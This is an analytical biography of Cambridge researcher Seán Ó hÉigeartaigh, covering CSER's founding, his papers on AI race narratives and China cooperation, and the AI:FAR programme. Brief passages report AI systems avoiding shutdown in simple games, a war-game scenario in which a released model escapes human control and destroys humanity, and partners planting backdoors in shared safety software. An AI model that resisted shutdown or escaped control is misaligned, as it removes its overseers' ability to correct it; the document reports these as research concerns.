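# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's work at Cambridge on existential risk and AI governance

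## Building the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2011 to 2023

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks and governance of advanced AI. He was the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and helped create another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that the two centres run together. His work matters partly because he entered the field when it was tiny. Beckstead (2014) reports in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* that the field then had three high-profile centres, at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT. Ó hÉigeartaigh was managing the Oxford centre while trying to raise money for the Cambridge one.

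An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave nearly this definition as executive director, in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. His examples were an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs and a nuclear war whose survivors struggle to rebuild civilisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue, by contrast, could beat a grandmaster but could not play checkers.

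### Genomics and Oxford

Ó hÉigeartaigh trained as a geneticist. He received a degree in human genetics from Trinity College Dublin in 2006, a diploma in statistics in 2007, and a PhD in genome evolution from Trinity in June 2012. His research there produced SearchDOGS, software that looks for genes that earlier surveys of a genome missed. According to the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment, researchers had used it to find over a thousand such genes in yeast species.

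He had left for Oxford before receiving his doctorate. In September 2011 he became project manager of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which shared premises and a director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). From September 2013 he was FHI's senior academic manager, in effect a deputy director. One of his main aims was to relieve Bostrom of management and meetings with funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh claims credit in his *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2015, for raising FHI's full-time staff from 5 to 16 and more than doubling its budget. Beckstead's notes from April 2014 list 12 staff and a budget of about £700,000 a year, which is consistent with that growth. The notes are not quite independent evidence, since Beckstead worked at FHI, warned readers of a possible bias, and was recording what Ó hÉigeartaigh had told him.

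More than 80% of FHI's money came from academic and industry funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh set up its partnership with one industry partner, the insurer Amlin, and chaired the steering committee. The partnership studied the "systemic risk of modelling". Insurers use mathematical models to estimate their exposure to catastrophes, and these models can contain hidden assumptions that stop being true when the world changes. If many firms rely on the same assumption, its failure can threaten a whole market. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced three years of funding for three researchers and a project leader. The school's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) describes the white paper that a working party of 30 academics and practitioners then wrote. Its main product was a scorecard that firms and regulators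 could use to measure how much systemic risk their modelling introduced. The project wasn't about human extinction, but it gave Ó hÉigeartaigh practice in persuading a conventional funder to pay for research on rare disasters, a skill CSER would need.

### From an announcement to a staffed centre

CSER had three founders: Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They launched it publicly in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Price then approached FHI about raising money together. In January 2013 the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta.

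In August 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* that the bid had passed two rounds. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) had agreed to house CSER. Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined its advisory board. Ó hÉigeartaigh would be "acting manager" for the next six to twelve months, and a donation from Tallinn would buy part of his time from FHI. If the European money came through, he expected to be hiring a full research team the following spring.

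By April 2014 the centre still had no research programme. Tallinn had given £60,000 in seed money, some of which had already been spent. A further £24,000 let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and increase his time there from 30% to 80%, or four days a week. CSER also had a commitment of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last three years, but a postdoctoral researcher would have cost about £20,000 a year more. All three founders had other full-time jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work therefore consisted of writing grant applications, organising workshops, and building relationships with officials and prospective advisers.

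Beckstead asked whether CSER needed to get going soon to keep its prominent supporters. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that it did, but said that the people involved knew it would take time, and that workshops and lectures would help in the meantime. He thought hiring one postdoc for a few years would be a poor test of the idea, and wanted a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of researchers. He and Beckstead estimated that a director, four postdocs and half an administrator's time would cost £1.5 million to £2 million over three years.

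Large grants began to arrive in 2015. The largest was $2,744,668 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh valued it at £1.8 million and listed three more: £0.8 million for a companion project on extreme technological risk, £0.3 million for work on the global environment, and £1 million for a centre on AI policy run jointly with Oxford. He was a co-investigator on all four. A CRASSH biography from about 2018 describes him as leading CSER "from concept to physical centre", securing its funding and recruiting its team. The record of those years supports this as a description of who did the daily work, but Price was the named director of the Templeton grant, and Tallinn's donation had paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time while he looked for the rest of the funding.

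Biographies also differ on when the executive directorship began. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* says he led CSER's establishment with its founders from 2013 to 2015. His CV dates the job from October 2014 and lists him at FHI until April 2015. In a CSER recruitment notice in autumn 2015, he wrote that he had left FHI to do the job full-time. These dates are compatible because he was acting manager from 2013, executive director from October 2014, and full-time in the post by autumn 2015. The CV is the best evidence for when he took the title, because he wrote it within about a year of taking the post.

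### The first researchers and their agenda

Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google, started in September 2015. Yang Liu, a logician and decision theorist from Columbia University, followed that autumn, and Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in biosecurity risk and forecasting, was due in February 2016. CSER had invited applicants in this first round to propose their own projects, but the Templeton grant specified the posts for the second. One researcher would study how to value preventing unlikely but enormous harms, another whether the culture of science suits managing extreme risks, and a third how to encourage responsibility among people developing powerful technologies without stifling them. The fourth post was an academic project manager, a role Ó hÉigeartaigh described as the centre's biggest bottleneck.

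The team grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, according to an update that Ó hÉigeartaigh signed (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016). By then, Avin was leading a group trying to classify global catastrophes by the critical systems each would knock out. Wintle worked on horizon-scanning, the structured polling of experts for early signs of new dangers. Catherine Rhodes studied the governance of biotechnology. Simon Beard and Dasgupta worked on population ethics, which concerns how to weigh the interests of people who do not yet exist. Liu and Price applied decision theory to AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rees worked on the responsible development of risky technologies.

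AI was thus one concern among several, and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated it as a long-term one in the Templeton interview. He said that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, but that systems 20 to 50 years later might be. Hardly any of the experts he had spoken to expected AGI in under 20 years, though many thought it possible around mid-century.

Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged several weaknesses at the centre. CSER was badly short of operations staff, and the terms of most of its grants ruled out hiring them. Its research leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, which he thought was partly because the reputations and leadership it started with had shaped which grants it could win. He expected later money to bring in more scientists and technologists. He also apologised for communicating poorly over the past year with the effective altruism movement, which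 tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and had been an early source of volunteers for the centre. The hardest problem was that, without new grants, CSER's funding would end in September 2018.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

CFI came out of CSER while CSER was still hiring its first staff. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust for a new centre to study the opportunities and challenges of AI. Price would direct it, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy. Bostrom would lead a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell one at the University of California, Berkeley. CFI launched in October 2016.

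In his introduction to the news release *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained how the two centres would differ. CSER's work on AI focused on catastrophe and superintelligence. CFI would keep long-term safety at its core but also cover nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons, and wider philosophical questions. He put more emphasis on the length of the grant. CSER, which he headed, had three years of funding, and he argued that ten years of funding would help turn a precarious research area into one where talented people could expect lasting careers.

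Ó hÉigeartaigh is more safely described as a co-developer of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence than as its cofounder. When Leverhulme made the award, the university said it was for a proposal developed with him, and the centre also credits him with co-developing it. A later Cambridge biography, *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, calls him its "cofounder", but the 2015 announcement gave him no position in the new centre, which planned to recruit its own executive director.

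### Changes of leadership, and a new institute

Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director until 2019 at the latest. Catherine Rhodes, previously CSER's academic project manager, took over the title that year and held it until 2021, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Catherine Rhodes*. Ó hÉigeartaigh also had a separate role leading the research. He ran CSER's major projects from 2015 to 2020, according to the Centre for Science and Policy, so this role overlapped with the executive directorship and outlasted it. During these years, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave wrote a 2018 paper on the idea of an AI race.

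The centre survived the funding cliff of 2018. In December 2019 it began a second grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, *A Science of Global Risk*, worth $1,606,435 over three years, with Rees as director. The earlier project served as a pilot for this one, which shifted the emphasis towards forecasting, modelling how risks interact, and writing policy proposals.

When Rhodes's term ended in 2021, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to run CSER as acting director (some sources say "interim director") until 2023. The centre put out 24 publications in 2022, according to *University of Cambridge* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's record of a $1 million grant it made. The institute, an American non-profit, singled out two of them, on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions, which suggests that the move towards the natural sciences had at least partly happened. Earlier funding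 from the institute had paid for a five-year director's post, and CSER could not have recruited anyone without it, according to the same record. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia, took the post in July 2023, and Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on to concentrate on AI governance and safety.

On 21 November 2023 Cambridge put CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI under a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as its director. The university's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* presented this as a way to bring historians and philosophers together with computer scientists and roboticists. The centres kept their names and their own heads.

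CSER's leadership remained unsettled after the merger. Connelly soon took a job back at Columbia, and in November 2024 the centre was advertising for a director. According to its advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, the contract was for one year to allow time to make the case for a permanent post. S. M. Amadae is the director in 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main position is now at CFI, where he is an associate director and programme director.

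## Early arguments about AI races and cooperation across cultures, 2018 to 2020

Ó hÉigeartaigh was still running CSER when he began to argue that calling AI development a race could make it more dangerous. He made the case with Stephen Cave, then executive director of CFI, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). They noted that this language was spreading, and not only in military contexts. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI, which brings together the leading AI firms, sponsored the award, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*.

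### Race talk, racing and winning

Talk of an AI race can do harm even if no race is under way. If American officials believe that China is rushing to build powerful AI, they have a reason to treat safety rules as delays and Chinese scientists as rivals. Chinese officials can then cite the American response as proof that China must hurry too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore assessed the risks of the narrative as well as those of a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites their paper, argues that both reduce the chance of technical precautions and of cooperation and dialogue between research groups.

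A real race adds stronger incentives to skip safety testing. Suppose two companies are about to release similar systems, and each needs six months to test its system properly. If only one tests, it may lose its customers and best staff. Both may then skip the tests, even though each would prefer that both test. A government that fears losing the race will also hesitate to regulate its own companies. A national regulator can sometimes solve the problem by binding all companies to the same rules, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this is hard to do between sovereign states. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a race could raise the risk of conflict. A state that expects a rival to gain a lasting military lead has a motive to act first.

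An AI race could avoid both accidents and war and still be dangerous, because it could leave one government or company with power that nobody else could check. In *AGI*, the slides for a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed the question of what happens if someone wins separately from safety and conflict. He described the AI of the time as many competitions with different and changing leaders, and acknowledged that competition can drive innovation. A race to AGI might be different if only one competitor could win and nobody could then catch up. The winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. Belief in such an advantage also increases the risks of accidents and war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the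 alternative seemed to be falling behind.

In 2018 there was good evidence that talk of an AI race was spreading and that it reflected real competition. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to national plans like China's and to companies competing for a small pool of researchers. The harms they described were conjecture, and they called them potential risks. Their argument about incentives can explain why a developer might cut corners, but not how often developers do.

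Other writers shared the worry but disagreed about whether a race existed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* held that one had long since begun in practice. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that there was an AI arms race but warned that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. The 2018 argument treats talk of a race as dangerous whether or not one exists, but the remedy differs. Changing the talk might prevent a race that is still mostly talk, while rivals who are already racing also need agreements that limit what they do.

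Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to respond to talk of an AI race, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. In his slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further into practical options, asking what a joint AGI project or a global agreement to share AGI's benefits might look like, and what arrangement would be good enough if the ideal one proved impossible. According to McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), arms-race rhetoric about the US and China had become more prominent over the previous five years despite these warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own position also hardened. In 2025 he argued that the story of a US-China race to AGI was substantially one that the West promoted, according to the summary in MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*.

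### How near the danger seemed

While he was writing about AI races, Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think AGI was close. In summer 2018, David Hulme asked him about the existential risk from machine intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the magazine Vision. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that researchers were nowhere near AGI and that it was very unlikely to arrive in less than a decade, with some experts thinking it many decades away. He expected people to be able to override AI systems for years and probably decades. Systems that took creative steps to avoid a shutdown existed only in very simple games, so he considered this a problem for long-term researchers and not something the average person should worry about.

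He was more worried that people would notice a machine's mistakes too late. His example was the stock market crash of 2010, when misbehaving algorithms helped wipe out a lot of value before anyone could step in. For the same reason, he disagreed that a reliable system needs no explanation. He imagined a medical system that was right 99.9% of the time, while a human expert was right 99.2%. He told Hulme that doctors would still need to know when the system failed, because it might fail in different cases from the expert.

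Much of the interview concerned deliberate misuse. In February 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written a report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about threats that might emerge over the following five to ten years. He illustrated its central idea with spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker tailors an email to one victim. It works far better than mass phishing, but in 2018 it took skilled people a lot of time. AI could pick out a wealthy target, gather details from social media, help draft a message and imitate a friend's voice. Many groups could then carry out attacks that had been practical for only a few. He also feared coordinated swarms of drones, and fake videos of politicians that would spread faster than anyone could refute them. He thought it naive to worry only about lone attackers, since states had motives to use these tools too.

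Ó hÉigeartaigh did not oppose AI. He called himself "inherently an optimistic person" and expected AI to reduce car crashes and help doctors find cancers earlier. He said electricity also had harmful uses but had done far more good than harm.

The interview covered both existing problems and ones that might never arise. Many researchers at the time studied only immediate problems, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, or only less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called this division a mistake in a two-page comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that the long-term camp should care about present problems because the policies, research directions and collaborations that people develop now could strongly affect what happens later. The near-term camp, in turn, could use the long-term camp's forecasting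 and contingency planning. This is a good argument for the camps to talk to each other, though it does not settle how to divide the money and attention they compete for. Their argument also gave Ó hÉigeartaigh a reason to work on cooperation with China long before he expected AGI.

### Cooperating with China despite disagreement

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) made the fullest version of that case. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Yi Zeng, Zhe Liu and Yang Liu, one of CSER's first researchers. The team came from institutions in Cambridge and Beijing, including Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper grew out of a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, and focuses on relations between Europe and North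 America on one side and East Asia on the other.

The authors considered mistrust one of the biggest barriers, especially between the US and China. Political tension contributed to it, as did a belief that "Eastern" and "Western" values could never be reconciled. Several people at the workshop knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. The barriers also included practical ones such as distance, visa rules and the dominance of English in scientific publishing. It was also hard to decide which issues needed a common rule. Countries might reasonably weigh trade-offs in healthcare differently, for example, but automated weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people could judge what was happening, and no country could remove that danger alone.

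The paper's main claim is that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust than people suppose. Its best example is one phrase in China's 2017 national plan for AI. In the translation the authors preferred, China aimed to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions translated this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", which changed one leading centre among several into the single leading centre. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then said that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 and that its government had said so. Together, these small changes turned a development goal into a plan for supremacy. The authors thought the plan mainly addressed the needs of China's own economy and society.

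The example is also relevant to the race paper, where Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh cited China's "ambitious goals for global leadership" as a sign of a real shift in strategy. But translation can explain only part of the rivalry. The same Chinese plan includes a line about building a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted in his 2019 slides.

The paper described similar confusion about China's social credit system. Western media often reported a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, while scholars who had studied the system described a patchwork of separate platforms, in which financial institutions gave most of the scores. Chinese observers also made mistakes, such as treating the US as typical of the West and overlooking Europe's different approach to privacy. As evidence that China took privacy seriously, the paper cited the Ministry of Public Security's ban on 100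 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet data privacy standards. The ban is evidence of limits on companies, but it doesn't show that the state limited its own access to people's data.

Surveillance is therefore a hard case for the paper. When a government uses AI to track a minority, as China has done with the Uighurs, its dispute with its critics does not come from misunderstanding. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues mentioned this tracking as a possible source of mistrust, alongside American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal justice. They accepted that deep disagreements would remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, but argued that countries can cooperate in some areas without agreeing in all of them, and that two academics can work together even if each strongly criticises the other's government.

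They also argued that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is a related idea, in which groups support the same rule for different reasons. The paper gives the example of human rights, which Buddhism and Western philosophies can both support even though they differ greatly over how important the individual is. Two countries might similarly agree to limit automated weapons, one to protect civilians and the other to prevent accidental war.

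Critics of this approach had objected that such agreements might be too thin to matter or too fragile to last. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors replied that a rule is more robust when several traditions justify it independently, and they ruled out cases in which one culture uses practical arguments to force its values on another. They also cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can reach practical agreements without settling fundamental ethical questions. The treaty is a poor precedent for AI because no nuclear-armed state had joined it.

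Conflicts of interest are harder to address than differences in values, because a state may understand a rule and still gain by refusing it. The authors acknowledged that powerful states and companies had little incentive to cooperate, but cited historical cases in which networks of experts had changed policy. Arms control specialists helped shape cooperation between the US and Russia during the Cold War, and ecologists helped countries coordinate to protect the ozone layer. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse footage, and Google later announced that it would not renew its contract.

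Their evidence on autonomous weapons is less encouraging, because experts could get the question onto the agenda but could not persuade several of the strongest military powers to accept a ban. Campaigners had brought the subject to the United Nations, and 28 countries supported a ban. The US, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one, while China would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not their development or production. The paper left the effects of power and political tension largely to later research.

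The authors wrote that if superintelligence became possible, designers would need to align it with human values, and global agreement on those values would become much more urgent. Agreeing only on practice might then no longer be enough. Most experts at the time expected such advances to take decades, but the authors thought that building the necessary collaborations might take decades too.

They recommended modest steps that universities could begin at once. Researchers from different regions should study together where global rules are needed and work out how to share research on AI safety. Institutions should pay for good translations of important documents, which would also show respect. Major conferences should rotate between continents so that the same people don't always bear the travel costs and visa problems. The paper also called for joint and exchange programmes for doctoral students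 and postdocs, having found hardly any fellowships in AI ethics and governance.

Some of this work had already started, including a series of cross-cultural workshops that ran from 2019 to 2022 with support from Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh (*The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*, 2023). About two and a half years after the paper's release, Gabbott called it "fairly remarkable" in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* and was surprised that so few people outside academia had noticed it.

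## Directing the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme

Ó hÉigeartaigh now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), the joint programme of CSER and CFI, where he works on AI risk and on cooperation with China. The earliest work in AI:FAR's *Research themes* suggests that the programme was running by about 2020.

AI:FAR aims to understand how AI could affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways, develop interventions that would reduce the risks, and work with governments, companies and others to get policies adopted. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, the programme looks for measures that would help in many possible futures. For example, better safety checks on AI in hospitals would be useful whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

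John Burden and Henry Shevlin direct the programme with Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to *AI*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The programme has four research strands, on foresight, governance, safety and global politics. Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield chair the global politics strand, which also belongs to a separate CFI programme on narratives and justice. Overlaps like this make it hard to separate AI:FAR's achievements from those of its parent centres.

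Jaan Tallinn, the CSER founder who paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time in 2013, was still a likely backer in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $280,000 that Tallinn intended to give for the programme's general support. The fund's main panel of six advisers recommended nothing for AI:FAR. A smaller panel on fairness recommended $233,000, and the rest came from a calculation averaging all the advisers' preferences. The fund warned that some listed grants might fall through, so Cambridge may not have received the $280,000.

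### Research and role-play

An AI company can claim that it tested a model thoroughly, but outsiders usually have no way to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 authors from many institutions, outlined technical and institutional mechanisms that could make such claims verifiable and help put ethical principles into practice.

Checking a claim about an AI system is a narrower task than investigating the system from scratch. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training data. An investigator might try to discover what data a model learned from, whereas a verifier only has to confirm or refute the developer's claim that it learned from a particular dataset. In principle, a company could therefore prove that it had kept a promise without revealing much else.

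The 2020 report is better evidence of the programme's work than of Ó hÉigeartaigh's own. Shahar Avin of CSER is listed second, Belfield fourth and Ó hÉigeartaigh forty-second. Bucknall and colleagues cited the report five years later when they defined verification mechanisms, so it had some influence on research. A link to any particular law or company policy is harder to establish. The methods were also immature in 2025, when Bucknall and colleagues judged that techniques for proving that software meets a specification were badly underdeveloped for language models.

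The programme's foresight research is meant to identify changes in AI before they become urgent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors studied the research communities behind popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare systems. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone looked for milestones that would give early warning of transformative progress. Their paper won the best paper award at a 2020 workshop on evaluating progress in AI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-organised the workshop, so the award is weak evidence of outsiders' opinion of the paper.

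Some of the research informed the programme's policy advice. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and two colleagues wrote that the crisis was an opportunity to use AI for global benefit, but that expanding its use so quickly would create problems. AI:FAR's *Recommendations* later called for AI to be governed in a crisis by anticipating problems, checking systems more rigorously and earning public trust through independent oversight.

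AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* also lists a role-play exercise about AI strategy, along with a 2024 paper on simulated AI races by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two others. Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University, moderates Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics run by a separate non-profit. The shared people and subject suggest that AI:FAR was involved in the game, but the extent of its involvement is unclear.

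TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 people, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the US blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator responded by raising the odds that China would invade Taiwan. A chart of possible technologies determined what each team could build next. By the middle of the game, human-level AI was within reach by 2027, but no team had spent anything that turn on safety research. The moderator warned the players that a catastrophe was only a matter of time, but they kept racing. One team then released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

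The designers built in their own view that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, so that ending is not evidence of how a real race would end. The players' choices are more informative, since the rules allowed them to invest in safety or work together. But this was one session with nothing at stake, and Gruetzemacher's stated purpose was to make players feel how quickly things could go wrong.

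Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that the White House began planning for AGI in 2022 with exercises that pitted the US against China. Senior officials evidently thought the method was useful, but TIME does not connect the exercises with Intelligence Rising, so they can't be attributed to the game.

### How soon, and who should regulate

In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AGI was very unlikely to arrive within a decade. His programme, AI:FAR, now describes AI in more urgent terms. Models are quickly reaching the top scores on benchmarks, and newer ones are better at tasks that require longer periods of independent action. Language models can also do some useful AI research, and AI:FAR expects further progress of that kind to have "profound implications" for how AI develops. If AI speeds up AI research, past progress becomes a poor guide to how soon AGI could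 arrive.

This is the programme's collective view. Ó hÉigeartaigh presumably accepts its outline, but it gives no date for AGI or probability of catastrophe, so it doesn't show how far his own forecast has changed since 2018. His research shows some continuity. In 2018 he discussed the need to know when a medical AI might fail, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he co-wrote, addresses the broader problem of anticipating how AI systems will behave.

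AI:FAR recommends that AI researchers consider how others might misuse their work when deciding what to study and publish. It also says that developers need better ways to assure the safety of systems used where failures can kill, and that nuclear-armed states should keep machine learning and autonomy out of the systems that control their nuclear weapons, either by agreement or on their own. This last recommendation doesn't depend on AGI, since a much simpler system could misread a warning signal.

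The programme recommends strengthening the regulators of individual sectors. It argues that this would probably work better "at present" than a new international AI organisation, because AI includes many different techniques and uses. A medical regulator, for instance, understands hospitals better than a general AI agency would.

That argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which now take up much of the programme's attention. The same model can answer medical questions, write software and help plan a cyberattack, so no single sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. Belfield has explored a very different approach. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI announces 16 grants for problem solving AI* lists his project on an international AI agency and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would centralise and monitor the development of AGI. The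 two positions are compatible if sector regulators handle ordinary uses of AI and an international body handles the most powerful models, but AI:FAR's recommendation does not make that distinction.

### Advising governments and working with China

Ó hÉigeartaigh has advised the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the United Nations and the British government "up to Ministerial level", according to the Centre for Science and Policy. He also leads projects on AI governance with researchers in China and elsewhere, and co-chairs the International AI Governance Programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

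The OECD role is the easiest to confirm, because the OECD's profile, *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*, lists him in its Expert Group on AI Futures. The other claims rest on official biographies. SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), his profile for an AI conference in Singapore, uses almost the same words as the Cambridge biography, so it adds little independent support. Its heading also calls him the director of CSER, a post he left in 2023.

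These biographies show that he has had access to officials and Chinese research leaders, but they don't mention a policy that changed because of his advice or an agreement that came out of the Shanghai programme. The best-documented product of his work with Chinese researchers is the 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation.

AI:FAR's advice matches government policy most closely on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, which is consistent with the programme's recommendation. Many other people wanted the same thing, and the agreement doesn't show that either government was following the programme's advice.

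### What rivals could safely share

One objection to this work is that helping a rival make AI safer may also help it make AI more powerful. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew of this problem. Bucknall and colleagues cite *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), which he wrote with Oliver Guest and Michael Aird, when they explain how safety research can advance AI capabilities as a side effect. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. This method can make a model both safer and more useful.

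Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, or it could help one rival catch up with the other. It could expose secrets, for instance if researchers had to describe a country's power grid to estimate how well AI could attack it. A partner could also hide a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues consider how serious these risks are in four areas of research: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluation.

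Verification did well because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors might similarly confirm how much computing power a company used to train an AI model without learning how the model works. They could still see a data centre's security systems, and a rival that helped design the checks could leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws. At an unofficial dialogue, Western and Chinese academics had proposed verification as a subject for cooperation.

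Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for when a company should stop and reassess a model. They consist mostly of what experts already know, so they reveal little. Companies in both countries have already made such commitments. In China, 17 companies signed the first batch of voluntary safety commitments published by a think tank under the industry ministry.

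Infrastructure is riskier, since a computing cluster that can run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. The risk of evaluating what a model can do depends on the subject. Rivals could test together for false or biased answers without revealing much, but a test of cyberattacks might require secret information. Some tests also use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, which a rival could use to improve its own systems. For example, just telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks.

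This is a good answer to the claim that all safety cooperation is too dangerous. It is less useful for judging a particular project, because Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from the nature of each area and did not measure how much information had leaked through real collaborations. There are plenty of collaborations to study, since China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

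A second objection is that cooperation can lend a rival legitimacy. A well-known foreign researcher who co-chairs a governance programme in Shanghai may help China look like a responsible leader on AI, whatever its government does with the technology at home. The 2020 paper argues that academics can work together and still criticise each other's governments. This is reasonable if they feel free to criticise, which may be difficult at a host's own conference.

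Protocols involve few technical secrets, but sharing work on them can still give a rival a political advantage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols are more political than the other areas and that governments may try to shape them to suit their own interests. They give the example of Chinese organisations promoting international telecoms standards that favour Chinese firms, though they consider such misuse of standards bodies the exception.

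Cooperation also requires the two sides to share some concerns. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024, reading them in the original languages. They labelled each passage by the risks and forms of governance it discussed, then judged whether the overlap between the countries was strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major risk they tracked except privacy. For example, both countries wanted AI systems to be reliable and wanted users to know more about how the systems worked.

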